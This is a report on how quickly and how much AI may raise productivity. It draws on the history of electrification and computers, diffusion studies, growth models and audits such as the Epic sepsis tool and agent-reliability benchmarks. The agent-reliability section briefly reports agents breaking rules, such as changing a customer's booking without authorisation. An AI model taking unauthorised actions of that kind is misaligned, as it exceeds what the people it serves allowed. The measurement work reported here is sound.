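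David attributes the delay mainly to old factories that still worked. Few owners would scrap a serviceable building and engine, so unit drive had to wait for new plants. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their product lines. Architects and engineers had to work out the new layout industry by industry. Cheap electricity depended partly on politics, because the large regional utilities could grow only after largely escaping regulation by town governments.

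Even without these obstacles, the largest gains would have come late. David notes that, mathematically, a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after half of its eventual users have adopted it. If adoption follows a logistic curve and every factory that switches cuts its costs by a quarter, productivity growth peaks when about 54 percent of factories have switched.

Electricity was not the only cause of the productivity surge of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the war, and Congress then restricted it. Industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to organise work better. David and Wright believe that the surge needed both electrification and higher wages. Britain's experience supports their view. By the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified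 as America's, but total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937.

Countries that started later could also move faster. By 1930 Japan, using borrowed technology, had gone further than the United States in switching its factories to electric power. Small motors allowed many Japanese workshops to mechanise for the first time. The 40-year figure therefore applies to a pioneer that had to discover the new factory layout by trial and error. Companies that adopt AI late may have a similar advantage if early adopters work out how to organise around it and later ones can copy them.

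### The computer's brief surge

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US labour productivity growth then slowed. According to David, it was 0.83 percent a year from 1988 to 1996, compared with about 3.1 percent from 1950 to 1972.

Some economists thought the official figures were missing the gains, and others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers. Daniel Sichel offered a simpler explanation, that firms did not yet own enough computers. He estimated that hardware and software together added only about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth between 1987 and 1993. David agreed that computers had not spread far by the time Solow wrote, but he thought the larger problem was that organisations had yet to change.

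He saw a close parallel with group drive. Many companies kept their central mainframes and added personal computers, which they often used as little more than screens for the mainframes. Staff spent time learning software that kept changing, and produced better-looking documents. Companies made these local improvements first because they were the easiest, but the improvements did little to change how people worked together.

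US output per hour eventually surged, growing by roughly 3 percent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s before growth faded, according to Frey (2026) in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*. Economists now call this pattern of an early lag and a later surge the productivity J-curve. David had argued since 1989 that slow growth was unlikely to last, and he was right. The comparison with electricity was less useful for predicting how long fast growth would continue. David and Wright treat the 1920s as the start of an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s, whereas the computer surge ended after about a decade. An economist who relied on the comparison in 1999 would probably have expected too much growth.

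### Arrival and depth

Electricity and computers are a small sample, but other studies cover many more technologies. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention, and adopted newer technologies sooner. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, in 139 countries. They found an average delay of 41 years, with a drop from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000.

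An adoption lag in this research is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. Since nobody recorded most arrivals, economists estimate them from the shape of the curve of later use. In simplified form, the model is:

log of use in year t = a + b × t + c × ln(t − v − D)

Here v is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − v − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. A longer lag moves the curve to the right. The term a measures how intensively the country uses the technology, and a lower value moves the whole curve down. The coefficients b and c describe the long-run trend and the early bend in the curve.

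How soon a country gets a technology and how heavily it uses it can follow different trends. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies, while falling further behind in how much they use them. Fink and colleagues put the depth of use in developing economies at 53 percent of the level in advanced ones, though they see signs that the gap is closing for technologies from after 2000. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the logistic curve, which fits counts of who has a technology over time, doesn't fit measures of how heavily people use it.

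The fall to 15 years does not by itself show that AI will transform economies sooner than electricity did, because part of the fall may come from missing data. If a technology from 2005 needs 40 years to reach some countries, it will not appear in their figures until 2045, so the data on recent technologies can include only the countries they reached quickly.

A more serious problem is that American factories had almost no adoption lag in this sense. Motors were driving factory machinery by about 1883, within two years or so of Edison's first power stations. The delay over the next four decades was in how fully factories used them. A chatbot on a public website can reach most of the world within months, so its adoption lag is close to zero, but that doesn't tell us how long companies will take to reorganise around it.

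### How far the comparison holds

Companies have far less to buy for AI than they had for electricity. An electric factory needed motors, new machine tools and often a new building, and someone had to build a power station first. An office worker needs a computer and an internet connection to use a chatbot, and most offices already have both. AI companies are spending heavily on data centres, but their customers don't have to wait for one to open nearby. The main cause of delay that David identified, old plant that was too good to scrap, should therefore matter less for AI.

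Whether this shortens the whole process depends on whether companies can add AI to their existing operations or need to redesign them, as they did for electricity. Rinehart (2026) raises this question in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, testimony to a US Senate committee. The history of the factories suggests that both may be true. Owners could add a large motor quickly, but it saved them very little. Giving every employee a chatbot and changing nothing else could be a similar step. Companies could do it quickly and it would show up in every survey of adoption, but most of the gain would come later.

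AI also improves while people are adopting it. Jack Triplett similarly objected to David's analogy in 1998, arguing that computers were getting cheaper much faster than electricity had, so electricity's timetable did not apply. David replied that electricity had also got cheaper quickly, by 10 percent a year between 1912 and 1920, and that the pace depended mainly on how hard it was to change everything around the technology. He also thought that constant upgrades had kept computer users from settling into efficient routines. A company that redesigns its work around this year's AI model may have to do it again two years later.

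His reply is less convincing for AI, because a motor could not help redesign the factory. AI can already rewrite old software, and it may come to plan much of the kind of reorganisation that delayed the gains from electricity. Rinehart borrows a distinction between "dynamos", which bring gains once firms reorganise, and "microscopes", which make invention itself more productive, and AI seems to be both. Computers are a partial precedent. Engineers used them to design better computers, but people still had most of the ideas. If AI takes over that part as well, the history of electric factories will be a poor guide to AI's effects.

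Frey draws the opposite conclusion from the differences. Computers sped up existing tasks, such as arithmetic and finding and moving information. AI produces the work itself, and its mistakes can look right, so an expert has to check it. In 2026 the prominent law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion with citations that an AI had made up, and the opposing lawyers caught them. Frey expects the time spent on checking to cancel much of the time saved until courts, insurers and regulators settle what counts as adequate care. He thinks we would be fortunate if AI matched even the computer's short surge. His argument is persuasive for law and medicine today, but it assumes that AI will keep needing this much checking, and more reliable systems would need less.

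Trust also takes time to build. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, describes adoption as a social process of spreading information and learning (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk published in his newsletter, How to Think About Technology, 2026). Hype encourages people to experiment, early adopters show what is possible, and most people wait until a tool is obviously useful and easy to use. Vinsel thinks AI tools have already proved useful for historical research, and he finds the way people are adopting them "totally normal, and boring even". His description is plausible, but it covers the steps of adoption more than their speed, and news of a useful tool now travels much faster than it did in 1900.

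Lambert thinks AI differs politically from the industrial revolutions, which gave ordinary people cheaper clothes, better lamps and indoor plumbing, because it has given most of them few tangible benefits. He worries that a backlash could hold AI back, as one did nuclear power in the United States.

### Why history cannot supply a date

Arguments about AI and delay rarely mention nuclear power. They usually cite electricity and the computer, which are famous because they succeeded, and anyone who studies only successes will find that a surge always follows the wait. Yet a technology that will never pay off can look much the same in its first 20 years. David himself warned that the benefits are not guaranteed, because societies can spend heavily on technologies that lead nowhere. Histories of famous inventions also tend to leave out how long older technologies stay in use. Edgerton (2008)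 points out in *The Shock of the Old* that Britain burned much more coal in the 1950s than in the 1850s. One shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts until 1962.

The two cases show that people can adopt a technology long before they reorganise their work around it, and that most of the gain can depend on the reorganisation. They also give a rough range for the delay. About 40 years passed between Edison's first power stations and the productivity surge of the 1920s, and about 25 between the microprocessor and the surge of the late 1990s. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the same intervals would put AI's surge between about 2047 and 2062.

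Those dates depend on the starting year. David counted the computer's delay from around 1970, but he could have started with the mainframes of the 1950s and found a delay of more than 40 years. Researchers also built the first neural networks in the 1950s, and counting from then would put AI's surge before 2000. David refused to use his analogy for this kind of forecast. He wrote that the computer's path depended on private actions, public policy and the expectations these created, all of which still lay in the future.

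## What economic models say about the size of the effect

To estimate the size of AI's effect, economists have to build models based on assumptions about what AI can do, how many firms will use it and how much it will save. Their estimates range from a productivity gain of less than 1 percent over a decade to growth of more than 20 percent a year. Fruits and Stout (2026) reviewed many of these projections in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* and concluded that the differences come more from assumptions than from data.

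### Acemoglu's early estimate

Many later estimates respond to one by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. He circulated it in spring 2024, when most of the evidence was about GPT-4 and its predecessors, and published the final version as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025).

His method rests on Hulten's theorem. When an activity becomes cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by roughly the saving multiplied by the activity's share of GDP. If haircuts made up 1 percent of GDP and became 10 percent cheaper to provide, total factor productivity would rise by 0.1 percent. Applied to AI, the theorem gives:

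rise in total factor productivity ≈ share of tasks AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu estimates that 19.9 percent of work is exposed to AI, using ratings of job tasks by Eloundou and colleagues. He expects companies to find it profitable to automate only 23 percent of that within ten years, so AI affects 4.6 percent of all tasks. On those tasks it cuts labour costs by 27 percent, the average of a 40 percent saving in an experiment on professional writing and a 14 percent gain in customer support. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4 percent.

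0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

The gain is 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Acemoglu then lowers it to 0.53 percent, because the experiments covered tasks with clear right answers and he expects AI to save less where the work calls for judgement that depends on context.

The weakest input is the 23 percent figure, which comes from research on computer vision (software that recognises images). Companies often had to pay for a computer vision system built for their own use, but they can rent a language model that somebody else has already trained, so more tasks should be worth automating. The formula also counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out any gains from new products or faster scientific progress.

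A few months later, Aghion and Bunel (2024) made two estimates in *AI and Growth*. They first assumed that AI would resemble earlier technological revolutions, which gave 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. They then used Acemoglu's formula with inputs chosen from their own reading of the research, and got about 0.7 points.

The inputs don't have to change very much to produce this result. Suppose 60 percent of tasks are exposed, companies automate half of them, labour costs fall by 40 percent and labour makes up 57 percent of the total cost. Then 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8 percent over ten years. Each input is at most about three times Acemoglu's, but because they are multiplied together, the result is about ten times his.

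Later estimates have mostly raised the share of tasks that AI affects. Fruits and Stout describe a 2025 projection by Arnon and Smetters of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, in which AI affects 10 percent of US GDP in the short run and 15 percent after two decades. Arnon and Smetters assume that current tools save about 25 percent of labour costs, which is close to Acemoglu's figure, and that this could rise to 40 percent as the tools improve.

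Researchers at Anthropic used records of how people use Claude to estimate that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, and 1.1 points to growth in total factor productivity, if AI spreads fully within ten years, according to TIME. The second figure is about 17 times Acemoglu's. It is probably too high as a forecast, since full diffusion in a decade is a generous assumption and conversation records don't show how long users later spent checking the answers. Still, Acemoglu's estimate now seems to describe what 2023's tools might have done with limited adoption. If AI affects a quarter of all tasks, his cost savings imply a total gain of about 3.6 percent over ten years.

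### Weak links

Hulten's theorem is an approximation that works best for small changes. If AI makes a large part of all work much cheaper, the gain also depends on the tasks that remain slow, which economists call bottlenecks or "weak links".

The simplest case is an economy in which every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions. AI makes a share *s* of the work *a* times as productive, and the people it frees move to the remaining tasks. A product that used to take one hour now takes s/a + (1 − s) hours, so output per hour becomes:

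Y = 1 / (s/a + 1 − s)

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Output if that work is 2 times as productive | 10 times | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50 percent | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 1.82 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 1.98 | 9.2 | 100 |

An AI that did half of all work instantly and at no cost would only double output. Once AI is ten times as productive as people at that half, improving it further at the same tasks adds little, but extending it to more tasks adds a great deal. The table assumes that workers can move into the remaining jobs, so it overstates the rise in output if, for example, programmers cannot become nurses or builders.

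Frey expects a weak boom because people must spend time checking AI's work, which he calls the "verification tax." The formula can include this time. If AI works instantly but checking takes 40 percent of the time a person would have needed to do the task, output rises by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2 when AI does half of all work, and by a factor of 2.2 instead of 10 when it does 90 percent. Checking reduces the gain most when AI does nearly everything, because people then spend most of their working time checking.

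Frey sees a further danger. Companies that hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts will eventually have fewer experts able to check the machine.

#### How easily people can switch

Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption. When something becomes cheap, people usually buy more of it and rely less on what is still expensive. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. At σ = 0 the proportions never change. At σ = 0.5, a 10 percent rise in the relative price of a task reduces its relative use by about 5 percent. The formula becomes:

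Y = [s × a^(σ − 1) + 1 − s]^(1/(σ − 1))

With σ at 0.5 and *a* unlimited, this simplifies to 1/(1 − s)². Output would rise fourfold if AI did half of all work at no cost, and a hundredfold if it did 90 percent. If σ is 1 or higher, output has no ceiling.

A modest change in one parameter turns a tenfold gain into a hundredfold one, and economists don't know its value well. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which originally comes from an estimate across only three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates range from below one to above one.

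#### A slow acceleration

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the idea of weak links to American economic history. A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved faster than people by at least five percentage points a year. If American businesses had automated nothing further after 1950, their total factor productivity would barely have grown by 2023.

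They then simulate the future, with automation of both production and research. Growth speeds up for at least 75 years and eventually passes 5 percent a year. But output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 percent higher by 2060. Two versions of the simulation look very similar for the first 75 years. In one, growth eventually becomes infinite, while in the other a few tasks always need people and growth falls back.

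Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers are very preliminary. They asked ChatGPT what share of each industry's work was automated at different dates, and they call this the weak link in their results.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between economists and AI researchers largely to weak links. The assumed speed of automation seems to matter at least as much, because weak links limit how far output can rise but don't determine how quickly it gets there. If AI took over half of all work within five years and output only doubled as a result, growth would still average 15 percent a year over those five years. Jones and Tonetti find slow growth partly because they base the pace of automation on the past. Anthropic's scenarios, which Charles Jones also helped develop, treat tasks as complements too, but in the extreme scenario,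 where AI takes over cognitive work within a few years, GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030.

### The case for explosive growth

Economists usually call growth explosive when it reaches about 30 percent a year, ten times the recent rate for the world economy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI that can broadly replace human labour could cause growth this fast.

Their case begins with diminishing returns. Give a worker a second computer and it will help less than the first did. In a standard model where capital earns 40 percent of income, doubling all machines and buildings while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only 32 percent (2^0.4 = 1.32). Investment alone therefore cannot keep growth high for long. But if machines can do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines also doubles the workforce, and output doubles too. The economy can then grow as fast as it can build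 machines:

growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose a country invests 25 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year. Rich countries produce roughly 33 cents of output a year for each dollar of capital, which the formula translates into growth of 3.3 percent. For growth to reach 30 percent, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.40 a year. A set of AI chips that cost $20,000 would meet that requirement if it did $28,000 worth of work every year. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that can replace people and are also cheap relative to what they produce.

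Erdil and Besiroglu add that a larger AI workforce would produce more ideas, which would make every machine more productive. Doubling the inputs would therefore more than double output, they argue. In a survey of growth models, Trammell and Korinek describe the two mechanisms as capital that can "self-replicate" and capital that can "self-improve", and conclude that sufficiently advanced AI is likely to do both. Rapid automation could also produce a burst of growth by delivering a large one-time gain within a few years.

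Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation, and find that none decisively rules out explosive growth. That is a fairly modest conclusion, since something that hasn't been ruled out can still be unlikely.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that the result depends on production no longer needing labour, so that output depends only on inputs people can keep accumulating. If production still needs land or another fixed input, diminishing returns do come back, but perhaps slowly. If land earned 5 percent of income in the example above, the capital stock could multiply a hundredfold before its growth fell from 30 percent a year to about 23. A more serious problem is an input that the economy cannot easily do without, as in the weak-link models.

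*AI and explosive growth redux*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes a model in which the economy grows very fast long before AI can do everything. Growth may exceed 20 percent a year once 30 percent of tasks are automated, but exceeding 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The result depends partly on how easily one task can replace another. The researchers had expected explosive growth, but they were surprised by how soon it arrived and how well the result held up.

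### What double-digit growth would require

Moll and Imas accept the mathematics. They write that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits, and that an ordinary textbook model can produce an explosion with innocent-looking numbers. Their objection is that five assumptions would all have to hold in reality:

1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People continue to spend heavily on what it automates.
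3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest in producing it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
5. Technology improves explosively because AI automates research and development.

#### Robots and physical work

Automating the whole economy would take robots as well as software. Software can spread almost instantly, but Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up?* that each robot has to be built in a factory from physical components. Even if robots became able to do most manual work tomorrow, production would need time to catch up. Until it did, construction, care and much of transport would limit how much the economy could produce.

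#### What people spend money on

The assumption about spending is harder to satisfy than it sounds, because when a product succeeds, it gets cheaper and its share of the economy shrinks. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Coyle 2026) gives the example of light. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work three hours to buy an hour of comfortable reading light. By the late twentieth century, they had to work less than half a second. The modern economy could not exist without electricity, yet generating it makes up only about 2 percent of Britain's GDP, and printing makes up 0.5 percent.

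The same thing happens in the weak-link model. Suppose people initially spend half their money on things AI can make, and σ is 0.5. When AI first doubles productivity in making those things, total output rises by 37 percent. Once that productivity reaches a hundred times its starting level, those things receive only 9 percent of spending, and another doubling raises total output by less than 6 percent.

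Moll and Imas say people could keep spending money on messy jobs, goods whose value lies in a relationship with another person, and scarce physical inputs. Coyle expects value to move towards human relationships, trust and things made by hand. She thinks growth comes from meeting people's remaining needs, so more capable technology doesn't guarantee growth.

Her argument is stronger for long-run growth than for the years when AI is taking over work. Electricity's 2 percent share today doesn't mean it added only 2 percent to output. The argument also depends on people continuing to want things that AI cannot provide cheaply. If most people turned out to be happy with an AI teacher or therapist, there would be fewer things left for them to shift their spending to.

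#### Buyers, investors and saboteurs

Standard growth models assume that all output finds a buyer, because people either spend their income or lend it to someone who invests it. In practice, workers who lose their jobs spend less, and a firm that expects weak sales may not build a factory even if AI would make it very productive. Korinek and colleagues say their model cannot generate this feedback.

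This risk is real for a few years, but a government can respond to it. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) notes that very fast growth could bring in much more tax revenue to support displaced workers. Expectations could also counteract the risk. Fruits and Stout describe a model by Aldasoro and colleagues in which households and firms that expect the gains spend early, and inflation rises.

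Cyber incidents seem the least likely of the five to decide the outcome. If attacks destroyed 5 percent of output every year, output would be 5 percent lower but could still grow at the same rate. To cut growth from 15 percent to 10, the damage would have to increase by more than 4 percent of GDP every year, which could happen in a catastrophe.

#### Research

Economists disagree most about automated research. In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI's help with research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. The effect is small because research still needs physical work, such as experiments, and new ideas take time to accumulate. A one-time increase in research effort also raises the eventual level of technology without permanently raising its growth rate. Korinek and colleagues think their figure is probably too low, because they leave out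 some of the ways better research speeds up automation and automation speeds up research. The strongest arguments for explosive growth depend on these effects.

Moll and Imas's baseline is 4 to 5 percent growth, because they expect automation to be uneven and spending to shift towards whatever AI leaves expensive. They call the uncertainty enormous and say they are not making a forecast. They suspect that people in AI expect faster growth because they extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy.

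### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September 2026, the Anthropic economists Korinek and McCrory, with three co-authors, published the model behind the three scenarios and an online tool that lets anyone change its assumptions. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. The shares of tasks in this table come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), and the growth rates come from Coyle.

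| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4 percent | 12 percent | nearly a third |
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | 1.6 percent higher | 8.3 percent higher | 32 percent higher |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Unemployment | almost unchanged | 4.6 percent | nearly 12 percent |

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* compares the modest scenario to the effect of the internet and calls the substantial one bigger than the internet or the railroad. The extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself.

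The gain in GDP is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, mostly because the share of tasks AI affects is about eight times as large. The rest of the difference comes from other assumptions, such as how much AI saves on each task.

The share of tasks depends on adoption as well as on what AI can do. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), AI in the substantial scenario can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people use it for only part of that work. Korinek told Michigan Public that even AI with amazing abilities will have no economic effect if nobody uses it. A gradualist and a believer in rapid change could therefore agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still choose different columns of the table because they expect different levels of adoption.

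The extreme scenario also casts doubt on Moll and Imas's claim that all five assumptions must hold. In that scenario, fast automation of office work is enough to push growth above 15 percent for a short time, without any rapid advance in robotics and with almost no contribution from new ideas outside AI. Keeping growth that high for ten years would be much harder, since by then AI would have taken over most office work and the economy would need robots or a surge of new technology.

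In the extreme scenario, the absence of robots also means that workers such as builders and electricians gain, because their work has become scarce. By 2030, wages in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 34 percent higher. Labour's share of all income still drops from 60 percent to 45 percent, and almost a fifth of cognitive workers have no job.

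Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks, how widely people would use it and how much it would save. When they put the median answers into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario. That shows what the public expects, but most respondents can't predict how fast companies will adopt AI any better than economists can.

Korinek and colleagues point out that AI's small effect on the US labour market so far fits both a modest scenario and the very beginning of an extreme one. In their model, almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027.

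## Audits of AI that did not work as advertised

Every estimate in the previous section includes a figure for how much AI saves on a task, which assumes that the AI can do the task. Auditors check this kind of assumption by taking a product people already use, or a model a company is selling, and comparing its results with what the seller promised.

Narayanan and Kapoor were known for such criticism before they wrote about AI as a normal technology. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) grew out of a 2019 talk by Narayanan whose slides went viral, according to Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype*. They use "snake oil" to mean AI that does not and cannot work as advertised. The book separates generative AI, which produces text, images and code, from predictive AI, which scores people on what they will do or what will happen to them. Judges use these scores to decide who stays in jail before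 trial, and employers use them to decide whom to interview. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that generative AI has improved enormously, but they write that predictive AI "will likely never work, because of the inherent difficulties in predicting human behavior."

### Why predictions about people fail

Much of the evidence comes from *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), which draws on 387 news stories, conference papers, competition descriptions and reports. It identifies 47 applications in which someone uses machine learning to predict a person's future and makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor later described these roughly 50 uses as mostly relying on decades-old statistics. The paper checks eight of the applications that were widespread and had serious consequences against seven criticisms, and finds at least partial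 evidence for every criticism in every case.

More computing power would not solve several of these problems. One is that much of what happens to people is hard to predict from any record of their past. Some crimes, for example, are committed on impulse. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, had access to 137 facts about each person. A simple formula using two facts did nearly as well, and so did people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

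Decisions based on a prediction can also change the outcome. A judge who sets higher bail because a defendant looks risky may make that person more likely to reoffend, and a lender who charges a risky borrower more makes the loan harder to repay. Past decisions similarly distort the data that programs learn from. One hospital program learned that patients with asthma were less likely than others to need readmission, but this was only because doctors tended to send them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. A hospital that relied on the program to decide who needed less care would have taken away the treatment that kept these patients' risk low.

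The data may also come from people unlike those the tool assesses. Courts across the United States use a risk score developed from a small sample of defendants in Ohio. Another tool draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, but some places that use it have less than a tenth of the rate of violent reoffending found in that data. The tool therefore overstates the danger in those places, and courts there detain too many people.

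Wang and colleagues conclude that such tools are illegitimate unless their developers can justify them, which is partly a moral judgement. Their review can't show how often predictive AI fails, because the search relied heavily on news coverage, which favours controversies, and the team chose the eight cases for their importance. Even a tool that predicts poorly may be better than the official it replaces, since human judgement is also noisy, expensive and biased.

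### The sepsis tool in US hospitals

The best-documented failure is a tool for predicting sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that doctors often miss but need to treat early. Epic Systems, whose software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released the tool in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. It scored every patient's risk every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals.

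Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the tool missed 1,709 of them, or 67 percent. It still raised alerts for 6,971 patients, of whom only 843, or 12 percent, had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. The tool identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time.

Researchers usually summarise such a tool's performance by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a random patient who gets sepsis a higher risk score than a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect tool has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the auditors found 0.63.

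Much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. The tool therefore learned to predict when doctors would notice sepsis, which gives little help to doctors who haven't noticed it yet. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. Karandeep Singh, one of the auditors, agreed that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition, but he thought the definition had little clinical use.

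Epic released a second version in 2022, with a newer type of model that each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. False alarms remain a problem. When the hospitals set the tool to catch 60 percent of cases, between 74 and 87 percent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The results also leave out the 10 to 30 percent of cases in which patients developed sepsis in their first hour before a routine blood count was available.

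Wang and colleagues used Epic's tool to illustrate the limits of prediction. The tool's second version suggests that much of the failure came from bad definitions and from selling the same model to every hospital, and Epic improved on both. But sepsis is a biological process, so this doesn't show that anyone could fix a tool that predicts crime or job performance.

The episode also complicates the gradualist view that people adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals installed this tool widely before outsiders had tested it properly, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. An adoption survey would have counted all of them as AI users, whether or not the tool helped their patients.

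### What a test score leaves out

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the real-world ability people think it measures. Predictive tools often lack it. ImpactPro, for example, selects patients for extra medical care by predicting how much their care will cost, but people with poor access to healthcare can be very ill and still cost little.

Tests of language models have the same weakness. Passing the bar exam shows that a model can answer many questions about the law. A practising lawyer also has to find out what a client has left out, negotiate with the other side and decide whether a case is worth bringing. Passing the exam is reasonable evidence of these skills in a human graduate, who learned the law in much the same way as other lawyers, but weaker evidence in a model that was trained on millions of legal documents and has never worked with a client.

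A bad test can also understate ability. Researchers found errors, such as wrong answers in the key, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a popular benchmark that simulates customer service. The agents' accuracy improved significantly when Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues removed the faulty tasks for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

### How small errors add up

Even a valid test may not reveal the capability-reliability gap, which matters most in long tasks. Suppose an agent must complete 100 steps and gets each one right 99 percent of the time. If mistakes are independent and any one of them ruins the job, its chance of finishing is:

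0.99^100 = 0.366

An agent that is nearly perfect at each step would therefore fail at almost two thirds of its jobs.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 60 percent | 0.6 percent | almost zero |
| 99 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent | 0.004 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent |
| 99.99 percent | 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent |

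Agents can often notice and correct their mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps but corrects nine out of ten of those mistakes does as well as one that gets 99.9 percent of steps right.

People who expect rapid change can also cite this table. Raising the success rate per step from 99 to 99.9 percent would barely show up on a test of single steps, but it raises the chance of finishing 100 steps from 37 to 90 percent. An agent could therefore do very badly at long jobs until shortly before it became good at them.

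### Two years of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 sound tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web and handling files. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and deliberately made some of the agents' software tools fail.

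They scored an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because its user knows what to expect. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36, and one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04.

Narayanan drew on these results when he described small gains in reliability in his keynote. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the request.

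Other results were better. Recent models estimated their own chance of success more accurately and were much less likely to break rules, for example by changing a customer's booking without authorisation. The overall reliability score leaves out rule-breaking because an average could hide a rare disaster. That is sensible, but it means the headline trend excludes one of the areas with the clearest progress. Two benchmarks are also a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general.

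How much unreliability slows adoption depends on whether a person checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants have spread widely despite their mistakes, because programmers review the output before using it. A customer-service agent that issues refunds by itself has no such safeguard.

### Research papers written by agents

The CRUX project (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), whose members include Narayanan and Kapoor, tests agents on long, messy tasks that a computer cannot grade. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes the project's first experiment, in which an agent successfully developed and published a mobile app.

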